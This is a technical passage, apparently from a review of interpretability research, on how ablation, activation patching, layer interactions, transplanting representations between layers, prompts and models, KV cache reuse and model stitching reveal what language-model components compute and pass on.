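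Removing a channel also doesn't show what it carries. The first module might send the name of the person who holds the football, for the second to look up, or it might work out the location and send that. He and Wu used two inputs to distinguish these possibilities. In the first, Jeff holds the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. They ran the model on the first input but replaced the first module's message with its message from the second input. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer is "room". If it passes the message on as a finished answer, the answer is "kitchen". If it looks up Bill in its own records, the answer is "hospital".

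The four models gave the combined answer, here "hospital", in 97.2 percent of 2,048 cases. Another model, trained on data that made the second module's records useless for these questions, passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases. It also failed without the workspace, so removing the workspace couldn't show whether a model combined the two facts or passed on a finished answer.

He and Wu then added a second learned route between the modules. In one version, this bypass started at zero, and training could develop it. It stayed unused, with no measure of its use exceeding 5 cases in 512. This result gives little reason to expect a transformer's skip connections to go unused, because they carry information at full strength from the start of training.

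In the other version, the bypass started with ordinary random weights, and training switched the workspace off for a random half of the examples. The bypass was the only route for those examples, and the two models trained this way learned to use it. The table shows how many of 512 questions they answered correctly.

| What the experimenters removed | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 364 | 363 |
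| Workspace, set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Bypass, set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Both, set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace, resampled from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Bypass, resampled from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both, resampled from another input | 109 | 124 |

Setting either route to zero barely reduced the number of correct answers, while setting both to zero eliminated most of them. Someone who knew only about the workspace and zeroed it would have concluded that the model barely needs it. Resampling did more harm because it put information about the wrong input on one route, which conflicted with the correct information on the other. A small loss after zeroing can therefore mean that a part is idle or that another part can replace it, and removing one part at a time can't distinguish these cases.

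Swaps showed that the models used both routes in ordinary runs. Swapping in one workspace message from another input produced the combined answer in 76 cases in the first model and 134 in the second, compared with 3 and 2 for noise of the same size. Swapping in messages from several rounds changed 158 and 211 answers through the workspace, and 171 and 123 through the bypass. He and Wu put the split between workspace and bypass at 48:52 and 64:36. Indirect effects don't generally divide a total into shares, but the effects of these two routes were nearly additive.

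The two routes also met again at the second module's query. The module forms this query from what it receives and uses it to select a record from its memory. When the researchers restored the original query in the last round, they undid 265 of the 266 changes made through the bypass in one model and all 154 in the other. An account that starts at the query therefore doesn't need to include which route delivered the name, although one that starts at the workspace does.

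A pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave a similar result on a task in which it first names a person and then looks up that person's locker code in a table. Swapping the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 of 128, so the name's position was a mediator. It was not the only route, because the model still answered 69 questions correctly, down from 100, when the experimenters replaced what attention could read from the name with an average.

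### What layers compute only together

Skipping a whole layer is another form of removal. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so we might try to explain a model by listing what each layer adds. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measure how far the updates depend on one another. Let h be the state before two layers whose updates are g₁ and g₂. Skipping a layer means passing the state on unchanged. The joint effect of the layers is

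(result with both) − (result with the first only) − (result with the second only) + h.

Most terms cancel, leaving g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h). This is the update the second layer makes after the first has run, minus the update it would make without the first.

For example, let h be 1. The first layer adds 2, and the second adds the square of its input. With both layers, the state goes from 1 to 3 and then to 3 + 9 = 12. The first layer alone gives 3, and the second alone gives 1 + 1 = 2. The joint effect is 12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8, which equals the amount the second layer adds when the first is present (9) minus the amount it adds when the first is removed (1).

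For a larger group of layers T, the formula uses inclusion and exclusion:

U(h) = sum over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × F_S(h).

F_S(h) is the result of running only the layers in S, in their usual order, and |S| is the number of layers in S. With three layers, we take the result of running all three, subtract the results of the three pairs, add the three single-layer results, and subtract h. This leaves the effect that requires all three layers.

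Kim and Lim divide the size of the joint effect by the size of the last layer's actual update. In the example, this gives 8/9, or about 0.89. The ratio can be greater than 1, so it is not a share of the update. If the second layer added 1 after the first layer but 5 without it, the size of the joint effect and the ratio would both be 4.

They tracked this ratio during the training of seven language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, starting from random weights or the earliest published version.

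| Adjacent layers in the group | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30–0.43 | 0.52–0.80 |
| 3 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.36–0.74 |
| 6 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.37–1.40 |

Joint effects grew in every model and for every group size from two to six. They also affected the model's predictions. The researchers subtracted the joint effect from the residual stream just after the group's last layer and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length, but the difference varied widely. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For groups of four in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

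These results are consistent with the claim that the full state determines everything that follows. In the example, the second layer adds 9 whenever it receives 3, whether the first layer produced the 3 or an experimenter set it. Later layers that use earlier results must have joint effects with the layers that wrote them, because if the joint effect of two layers were always zero, the second would make the same update whatever the first had written.

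The results count against explaining a model as a list of separate layer contributions. "The first layer adds 2 and the second adds 9" is true of one run, but without the first layer, the second would add only 1. A useful explanation has to include the second layer's rule, which is to add the square of its input. The large six-layer effects suggest that adding a correction for each pair of layers wouldn't be enough to fix the list.

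However, skipping layers may distort the measurement. A six-layer effect combines 64 runs, and in 57 of them at least one layer runs after a skipped one. The later layers then receive states that did not occur in training, and their updates may be large for that reason alone. Random weights haven't adapted to any particular kind of state, so some of the growth during training may reflect a growing sensitivity to missing layers rather than more joint computation in ordinary runs. Kim and Lim also studied only adjacent layers, so their results provide little evidence about layers that are far apart.

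A layer may have a large effect by itself even if it interacts little with its neighbours, so a weak joint effect doesn't mean that a pair of layers is dispensable. In Pythia-1B, removing the adjacent pair with the weakest joint effect raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the pair with the strongest joint effect raised it only to 90.6.

### The same feature in different contexts

A feature's effect may also depend on the rest of the state. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed each time. If a feature pushed the model towards a fixed set of words, these changes would all point in roughly the same direction.

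Some of the features were active when the model copied a word from the prompt, followed a rule given there, or translated a word. The researchers found 239 such features across three kinds of autoencoder and four tasks. Only 3 had effects in a consistent direction, 3 had effects limited to a few directions, 74 had widely scattered effects, and 159 fitted none of the method's patterns.

Yet removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent in a task where the prompt showed which label goes with which words. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average. Scattered effects make sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the score of a different word each time.

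Features for facts about cities and countries were somewhat more regular. Between 14 and 36 percent of the features with enough data, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with a simple structure, but usually along several directions. Only 25 of 10,632 features had a single consistent direction.

A varying effect is compatible with mediation by content. In the equality circuit, the direction of B1's effect on the output depends on B2, yet B1 carries exactly the content C requires from it, namely whether the first pair is equal. Testing the condition for mediation by content means comparing activations while the rest of the state stays the same, but Hoang and colleagues varied it. Their result rules out explaining most of these features by a fixed effect on the output, but leaves open whether the features carry sufficient content for the next step.

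In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) work out why the effect of a direction varies. They represent a concept by a set of words that express it and ask how a small push along a direction changes the total probability of those words. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three factors:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

- **Capacity** is how much the push changes the model's scores for next tokens at all, with more weight on likely tokens.
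- **Responsiveness** depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, it equals √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 0.5, but only about 0.1 when q is 0.01 or 0.99.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the scores and membership of the concept's set of words. It is negative if the push mainly favours other words.

Capacity, responsiveness and alignment can all change with the context even though the concept's direction stays the same. Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models and compared the highest and lowest quarters of cases on each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of pushing along the concept's direction by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. With low alignment, the push could make the concept's words less likely.

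Capacity was high along only a few directions. The median number of these directions across layers was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1 percent of the residual stream's dimensions. If this also holds for the models that Kim and Lim studied, their random vectors were a weak baseline, because most random directions have little effect.

The best direction for promoting a concept in one context also worked poorly in others. It kept less than a tenth of its alignment in early layers and at most 40 percent in later ones. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a direction chosen to be best in one context will depend on details of that context, and another direction might work moderately well in all contexts. Consistent with this, restricting probes to directions with high average capacity improved median steering scores by 17 to 118 percent and lowered the accuracy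 of detecting the concept by about 3 percentage points.

### Written reasoning as a mediator

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text can act as a mediator that anyone can read. But later tokens can also draw on the question directly, so the text is not the only route from the question to the answer. The written steps might determine the answer, or the model might reach the answer by another route and produce the steps alongside it.

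Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose an index of how much the answer depends on the text. They run a model on a question with reasoning and on the same question without it. At one layer, they replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with those from the run without reasoning and measure the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer. They then do the same at an equal number of random other positions. If the drops are D for the reasoning and D₀ for the other positions, the index is

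(D − D₀) / (D + D₀),

or 0 if D₀ is at least as large as D. They also set the index to 0 when both drops are tiny, and define bypass as 1 minus the index.

If D is 0.6 and D₀ is 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.5, so the index measures how specific the damage is to the reasoning tokens, not how much the answer depends on them.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average index over all layers was low for every model tested. The highest was 0.123, for a small model that routes each token through a few of many subnetworks. Phi-4-mini-reasoning had an average of 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special training for reasoning. In most models, only some layers had a positive index, and in Qwen3-4B the index was 0 at every layer.

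For an older model, DialoGPT-large, the index ranged from 0 to 0.868 across 20 school mathematics problems and was 0 for five of them. It tended to be higher for problems that needed more steps. On questions about common misconceptions, it was almost always close to 0.

A low index doesn't mean that a model ignored the text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention may already have moved the information from the reasoning tokens to other positions at an earlier layer. Replacing the reasoning tokens' activations after that layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depended on the text. The same problem arose when researchers patched the family stories.

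The prompts also limit the findings. For the yes-or-no questions, the "reasoning" was a list of facts and intermediate questions supplied with the dataset. For the misconceptions, it was only the instruction to think step by step, so a score near 0 is unsurprising. For the mathematics problems, it was a full written solution, also included in the prompt. The study therefore mostly tests whether models use text provided by someone else. The replacement activations are another weakness because they come from the same token positions in a shorter prompt, where there is different text or none at all.

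A model can also use written steps to get around damage inside it. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process both images and text. A model sees two example pictures that share a pattern, such as small, large, small, and a made-up word for both. It then chooses which of two new pictures the word also describes. One has the same pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the old objects but breaks the pattern.

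The researchers swapped the output of each attention head in Gemma-4-26B between trials and found a few heads that strongly push the model towards choosing the shared pattern. When they set the three strongest to zero, the model's direct answers fell to chance. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, with those three heads still set to zero, it chose the shared pattern in 100 percent of cases.

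The three heads are therefore necessary for direct answers but not for answers after written reasoning. This is likely because the model describes each picture in words and then compares the descriptions, so the pattern reaches the answer through the text. But reasoning also gives the model many more passes to compute the answer, and the other heads can still read the pictures during those passes. Researchers could test whether the text carries the pattern by changing "small, large, small" in the written steps to a different pattern and checking whether the answer changes to match.

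## Experiments that move a representation to another layer, prompt or model

When researchers swap a representation between two inputs at the same place in a model, the old and new versions still share much of their history, because the same layers produced both. A harder test moves a representation to a place where it could not have arisen, such as an earlier layer, a prompt that sets a different task, or another model. If later computation needs only the content, the representation should work there too. If it doesn't, either the content is missing or the receiving layers can't use it in that form.

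### A middle answer that later layers must look up

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If it must answer without written reasoning, the intermediate answer, Lennon, exists only as an activation. Later layers then have to look up his spouse, although the prompt never names Lennon.

Models often fail to answer two-step questions even when they can do each step separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured how often this happens. Across four tasks, the failure rate was 72 percent for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 39 percent for one with 405 billion.

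Newer models do better on two- and three-step questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of two-step questions and 3.9 percent of three-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 and 34 percent correctly. All the models tested scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

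Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46 and 18 percent until Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. So a shortage of layers can't be the whole problem, unless the extra positions help the model find the middle answer sooner.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the middle answer with Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024). They used a second prompt that described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ended with "x". They replaced the vector for "x" with the one from the last token of "Imagine" and let the model continue the text. If it named John Lennon, they counted the middle answer as present in the copied vector.

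In six models, the middle answer was found for between 41 and 78 percent of questions. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last token of the question. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the middle answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5.

These layer numbers may be too low. After the transplant, the second run applies its remaining layers to the vector, so it may finish a lookup that the first run had only begun by the original layer, especially when the vector enters at an early layer.

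Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when the middle answer appears too late, after the layers that could have looked up the next fact. In Llama 3 8B, the middle answer first appeared at layer 11.9 on average on questions the model got wrong, three layers later than on those it got right. But timing alone is a weak explanation, because the delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the middle answer appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

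### Answers without a visible middle step

A model may also reach the right answer without forming the intermediate one. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied Llama 3 3B's final output step to its intermediate activations, a method called the logit lens. When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, they found the English antonym in these activations. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even though the answers were correct.

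Across all tasks, 82 percent of examples showed either a strong sign of a middle answer or almost none. The sign tended to be weak in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a good estimate of the answer's output vector (R² = 0.65). The model may have learned to associate these inputs and answers directly. Failing to find the director with the logit lens doesn't prove that the director is absent, but it means we can't assume the model takes a middle step just because the question has one.

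With more steps, the final answer can appear at an earlier layer than the middle answers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the middle answer appeared at the subject's position at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first middle answer at layer 5.6.

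Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many related facts in parallel and later attention selects among them. An early trace of the final answer might also be an association between the subject and that answer that the model would have without the intermediate steps. In both cases, part of the subject's influence on the final answer bypasses the intermediate answers, so they are not complete mediators.

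### Feeding a late result to an earlier layer

If a model finds the intermediate answer to a multi-step question too late, moving that answer to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tried this with a method they called back-patching. They ran a question through the model, recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The model then had more layers left to look up the next fact.

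They did this for questions that the models had answered wrongly even though they could supply both facts. For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and position, back-patching gave the right answer for at least one pair of layers. An earlier layer can therefore sometimes use a vector that only later layers normally produce.

The percentages overstate how reliable this is, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.1 percent chance of giving the right answer by luck, 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶, or 39 percent, of the questions would count as repaired. Pairs of neighbouring layers are far from independent, so fewer would count as repaired by luck, but using the best pair for each question is still a generous standard.

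Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, offer a different account of the failures. They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared three possible answers. The model preferred the correct answer (Leopold) in 52.3 percent of cases, the middle answer (Maria, his mother) in 42.4 percent, and the answer that skips the first step (Constanze, Mozart's spouse) in 5.3 percent.

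According to Yu and colleagues' analysis, information about the mother reaches the last position at about layer 28 of 32. In the few remaining layers, this information raises the score of "Leopold", the final answer, but it raises the score of "Maria", the intermediate answer, more. The later layers use the intermediate answer partly as the output and partly to look up the final answer. The researchers therefore added a trained form of attention that lets lower layers draw on higher-layer vectors. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with this addition matched an ordinary two-layer one.

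### Queries moved between passes of a looped model

Looped language models run the same stack of layers several times, so researchers don't have to search for a suitable pair of layers. They can insert a vector from the third pass at the same layer in the first pass, where the same weights will process it. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, used two such models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which run their layers four times.

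Each prompt listed which box each of four people had and which colour was in each box, then asked a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" After one pass, the models got nearly all one-step questions right but failed on 42 and 35 percent of the two-step ones. Mu and Wang selected questions that a model got wrong after the first pass and right after the third. They then repeated the first pass, replacing the attention queries at the last position with those from the third pass.

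This corrected 90 percent of the selected failures in the smaller model and 97 percent in the larger one. Third-pass queries from a different question corrected 24 and 21 percent, about the same as guessing among four colours. Unlike in back-patching, the researchers chose the places in advance, so the result can't be explained by a search for layers that happened to work.

In a second experiment on new prompts, they moved keys and values instead.

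| What they moved from the third pass to the first | Failures corrected, smaller model | Failures corrected, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries at the last position | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| Keys and values of the two relevant facts | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| Keys and values at all earlier positions | 13.7% | 11.2% |

The first-pass keys and values therefore contained enough to answer most of these questions, but the model lacked the right query. The transplant did not move just one compact middle answer, because every layer and head received its own third-pass query. In the upper layers, those queries could have included the results of much later computation. The smaller model couldn't produce a colour after one pass, with or without the transplant, so its figures show only which of the four colours ranked highest.

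The effect was much weaker for natural questions about passages of text. In the larger model, the right queries corrected 34 percent of failures and queries from other questions corrected 19 percent. In the smaller model, the figures were 7 and 6 percent. Mu and Wang also moved queries from deeper to shallower layers in two ordinary transformers and found little benefit, but these moves spanned at most 16 layers, compared with 48 in the smaller looped model.

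### Content in a form the next layers can't use

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the content of a middle answer from the later layers' ability to use it. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The training data also included two-step questions built from 95 percent of these facts, while the other 5 percent appeared only as single facts.

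To test whether the history of the middle answer mattered, they replaced its vector at layer 5 with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. In the earlier example, this would mean taking "John Lennon" from a question about who wrote a certain book and using it in the question about Imagine. Early in training, the replacement often led to a wrong answer. As training went on, this happened less often, and the model also got better at new two-step questions. The later layers had come to depend on the entity but not on the fact that had produced it, which is the condition for mediation by content.

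However, the model never learned to answer questions whose second step used one of the 5 percent of facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to how the model learned those facts. When a prompt states an entity and a relation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so training never required the upper layers to look up those facts from a vector. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this last step almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions.

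Zhang and colleagues then made the model run its first four layers twice instead of using eight separate layers. The vector for a middle answer became similar to the vector for the same entity named in a prompt. Their cosine similarity rose from −0.003 to 0.81, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 percent when only the second fact came from the 5 percent, and to 84 percent when both did. A Llama-style model trained on natural-language facts reached 74 and 62 percent in the same two cases.

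*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that patching in the middle entity also failed to let the model answer two-step questions built from unfamiliar combinations. Adding training sequences in which an entity leads to itself was a simpler remedy. It helped, probably because the model then learned to use the same entity as both an output and an input.

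Training on larger collections of text doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For those people, the best GPT-2 model correctly answered 76 percent of new two-step questions. For everyone else, accuracy was 1 or 2 percent under all nine training mixtures, although models could reproduce up to 97 percent of the single facts.

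Two-step accuracy also depended on the form of the training texts. It stayed at 2 percent when the texts named the friend before giving the birthday, but when they left the friend out, it reached 54 percent with ordinary sentences and 71 percent with a structured format. A text that names the friend doesn't require the model to find the friend internally and then use the result.

Models seem to use natural facts more easily than invented ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Even so, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that two-step recall barely emerged in models trained from scratch on up to 1 trillion tokens of public text. All the models scored at least 99.1 percent when asked directly for a person's birth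 year. Only those with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent on the two-step version, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

These studies weaken the argument that a failure at the second step means the middle answer was missing. Layers that never learned to take that answer as input may be unable to use a vector that contains it, wherever the vector came from.

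### Moving a value or an operation to another prompt

A model might learn an intermediate answer that works only for one final question. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-27B by moving its representation of a country between prompts that asked for different things. One prompt paired universities with calling codes and ended with a university in, say, Switzerland. The other paired cities with capitals. Neither prompt named a country, and the model had to work out both rules from examples.

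The researchers copied the output of two neighbouring attention heads at layer 24 from the first prompt into the second. The model should then have favoured Switzerland's calling code, 41, if these heads carried the code, or Bern if they carried the country. Before the copying, the capital of the country in the first prompt typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's answers. Afterwards, it moved into the top ten at least 73 percent of the time and became the first choice more than 40 percent of the time.

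This is good evidence that later layers can use the country to answer a question other than the one it was computed for. In many cases, however, the new capital did not come first. One likely reason is that other parts of the model still carried information about the original country.

Researchers can move an operation between prompts, as well as a value. In 2024, Todd and co-workers showed that a model given examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, forms what they called a function vector. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many such prompts and added the result to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. The model then often gave the opposite of the new word in that prompt, although only the vector specified the task.

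*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* extends this idea to operations that vary by degree. Its small models had to infer from examples which number, k, to add. The vectors for different values of k lay almost on a straight line, and moving a vector along the line made the models add intermediate numbers. A transplanted vector can thus specify "add 4" without specifying the number to add it to.

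Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show that such a vector doesn't always exist, even when a model gets every answer right. They trained small models to continue patterns of arbitrary words that followed the rule ABA or ABB. To switch a model from one rule to the other, they took the activation at the word that distinguishes the two rules, subtracted the average for the first rule and added the average for the second. They tested this on prompts with new combinations of words.

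With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, moving the rule vector made the model switch to the other rule's answer in every case. In another version, each word always played the same role, A or B, during training, so the model could succeed by remembering each word's role. It still answered nearly all ordinary prompts correctly, but moving the rule vector had almost no effect. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy whether a model has content that carries over to new material.

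The variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. With 100 words and two rules, the transplant worked 5 percent of the time when accuracy first reached 95 percent. With ten rules and the same 100 words, it worked 95 percent of the time. A network without attention also reached 100 percent with a large vocabulary.

### Labels that point into a prompt

Some representations are useful only with the prompt that produced them. A model can store a value, such as "Lennon", which means the same thing in any prompt. It can also store a pointer, a label that tells later layers where to find the value. A pointer moved to another prompt can lead to a different value, just as "second book on the top shelf" leads to a different book in each library.

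Li and Webb tested this in November 2026 with prompts that list two people and an attribute for each, then repeat one name. For "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", the answer is "friendly". A model could reach this answer by marking Alice with a label for "first pair" and then using that label to retrieve the attribute. Feng and Steinhardt had proposed such labels, called binding IDs, in earlier work on language models.

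To separate the label from the value, Li and Webb moved attention-head outputs at the repeated name from this prompt into two other prompts. The table shows the expected answer for each prompt.

| What we move from "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" | Answer to "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" | Answer to "Alice tall Bob friendly Alice" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | friendly | tall |
| The label "first pair" | tall | tall |
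| The value "friendly" | friendly | friendly |

In the first column of answers, the pairs have changed places but Alice is still friendly. If we move the label, the model retrieves Bob's attribute from the first pair and answers "tall", which is wrong for both prompts, including the one that supplied the label. In the last column, the attributes have changed places instead. Moving the label makes no difference there, because Alice is in the first pair in both prompts, but moving the value changes the answer.

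Two heads in the first layer produced most of the effect expected from a label, while heads spread over several later layers produced the effect expected from a value. This is consistent with the model first finding the label and then using it to fetch the attribute.

Li and Webb also replaced the average activation for "first pair" with the average for "second pair", or the reverse, at the repeated name. They estimated the averages from half of the names and tested the replacement on the other half. The model gave the other person's attribute in every case when the vocabulary was large and any word could be a name or an attribute. It did so in 44 percent of cases when each word had a fixed role in training, and in 23 percent when the vocabulary had only five words. These were small models trained only on this task, so a large language model may use labels less consistently.

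Mu and Wang's looped models show such a mixture. They moved third-pass queries between two prompts that asked about the same person but gave that person different boxes, and arranged the colours so that each possible explanation predicted a different answer. Suppose Bob has box D in the first prompt and box A in the second. A query that carries "box D" should make the model output what box D contains in the second prompt. A query that carries the finished answer should give the colour from the first prompt, and one that carries a position should give the colour on the corresponding line.

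| What the transplanted queries seemed to carry | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The box | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| The position of the line | 26.2% | 34.8% |
| The finished answer | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| Nothing new (the original answer stayed) | 15.5% | 9.0% |

With four colours, chance is 25 percent. The box was the most common explanation, and in the larger model the position of the line also had a clear effect. Mu and Wang did not vary the order of the lines independently of the boxes, so they could not fully separate the two effects. On natural questions, a similar test gave no clear evidence that the queries carried the middle answer. The model followed the transplanted middle answer in 27.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent when the queries came from an unrelated question.

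A pointer can still satisfy the condition for mediation by content, because within one prompt any activation that means "first pair" should lead to the same answer. In another prompt the same pointer refers to something else, so an explanation of the later layers has to include what it refers to. In Patchscopes, a pointer moved into the prompt about Syria and Samsung would refer to nothing relevant, so a failure to decode anything there doesn't show that the vector carried no information.

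### Reusing the keys and values of a passage

Language models store the keys and values of tokens they have read in a KV cache, so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token. Many services give a model the same documents repeatedly in different combinations. They could save time by computing each document's keys and values once and reusing them, but these would come from a different context.

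One part of the difference, the position encoding, is easy to correct. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key and query through angles proportional to that position, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. If a passage moves from position 5 to position 105, we can rotate its keys by another 100 steps and get the same position information as a fresh run. Mu and Wang made this correction when they moved queries between questions of different lengths.

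The missing context is harder to restore. Suppose one passage is "Marie Curie discovered polonium" and the next is "She was born in Warsaw". Attention can add information about Curie to the vector for "She" only if the model processes the passages together. In the first layer, a token's keys and values depend only on the token and its position, so they are safe to reuse. From the second layer on, they also depend on information the token has received from earlier tokens.

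CacheBlend (Yao et al., 2024) reuses cached keys and values in a new context, recomputing them only for the tokens where they would change most. It uses the differences in one layer to choose which tokens to recompute in the next, since the same tokens tend to have large differences in both. In the paper's tests, recomputing roughly 15 percent of the tokens kept answer quality close to that of a full run, while reusing everything unchanged made answers worse.

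Later systems repair the connection between passages in other ways. EPIC still runs the original model and recomputes a few tokens at the start of each passage, because a model that reads a passage alone tends to give its first tokens an unusually large share of attention. KVLink adds special tokens trained to connect separately cached passages, so its success shows that the cached content is recoverable, but not that the original layers could have used it unaided.

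These results suggest that, on average over ordinary documents and questions, the earlier context makes little difference to what later computation needs from most tokens. In the Curie example, only one of the five words in the second passage has to change, but every question about where Curie was born could depend on it. How much we must recompute therefore depends on how much the passages refer to one another and on what the user asks.

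Mu and Wang measured how much accuracy a looped model loses when later passes reuse the first-pass keys and values at every position before the last. The queries at the last position still updated as usual. On two-step questions, the smaller model kept 35 percent of its normal accuracy gain between the first and third passes, and the larger model kept none.

Updating keys without their values can also be worse than updating neither. When Mu and Wang fixed only the values of the two relevant facts as they were in the first pass, the larger model did worse after three passes than after one. When they fixed the keys of those facts as well, it kept 41 percent of the gain from the extra passes.

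This need not conflict with the finding that third-pass queries could answer most questions from first-pass keys and values. In that experiment the researchers supplied finished queries, while here the model had to form them from the old cache. The same stored passage may therefore contain enough information for the last lookup but not for working out what to look up. Mu and Wang suggest that updating the cache may help the model form its queries, though they have not tested this.

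### Connecting one model to another

A representation's history is completely different if another model produced it. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of model A to the later layers of model B. The two models usually arrange their activations differently, so a connecting layer s translates between them. The output on input x is

g_B(s(h_A(x))),

where h_A is A's upstream computation and g_B is B's downstream computation. The researchers keep both models fixed and train only s.

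Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that they could often join classifiers of the same design with little loss of accuracy, even if the classifiers had started from different random weights or been trained on different objectives. One interpretation is that the models had learned similar content but arranged it differently.

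But the connecting layer could be computing part of what model B needs. Suppose model A's layer holds the four raw inputs of the equality circuit, and model B's later layers need B1 and B2. If the connecting layer has a hidden layer, it can learn to compare the inputs. The joined model will then work perfectly, although A never computed whether either pair was equal.

A simpler connecting layer rules out this example. An affine map, which can only multiply inputs by weights, add them up and add a constant, can't compute equality. For any affine function f of two bits,

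f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0).

If f computed equality, the left side would be 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side would be 0 + 0 = 0.

Even an affine map can replace layers whose computation is simple. In the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a linear map did almost the same job as the last three layers for single facts. If we stitched that network to another after layer 5, an affine connecting layer could do this job itself, and we might wrongly conclude that the second model's layers could use the vector. Two-step questions would be a better test, because the linear map approximated the last three layers much less well on them.

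In 2025, Fu and co-workers introduced Cache-to-Cache, which connects language models through their KV caches. Both models read the same prompt. A small trained network translates the first model's keys and values and combines them with the second model's, and the second model then writes the answer. Fu and co-workers reported that this was more accurate than having the first model send the second a written message, and about twice as fast.

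This shows that one model's activations can help another, but not that the transferred cache is enough by itself. The receiving model also gets the question as input and could often answer it without help. The connecting network has also been trained on examples, so it may improve the answers in ways that don't depend on what the first model computed about this question. We could measure that effect by giving the receiving model a translated cache from an unrelated prompt, as Mu and Wang did with queries. If accuracy stayed high, most of the improvement would be due to the connecting network.

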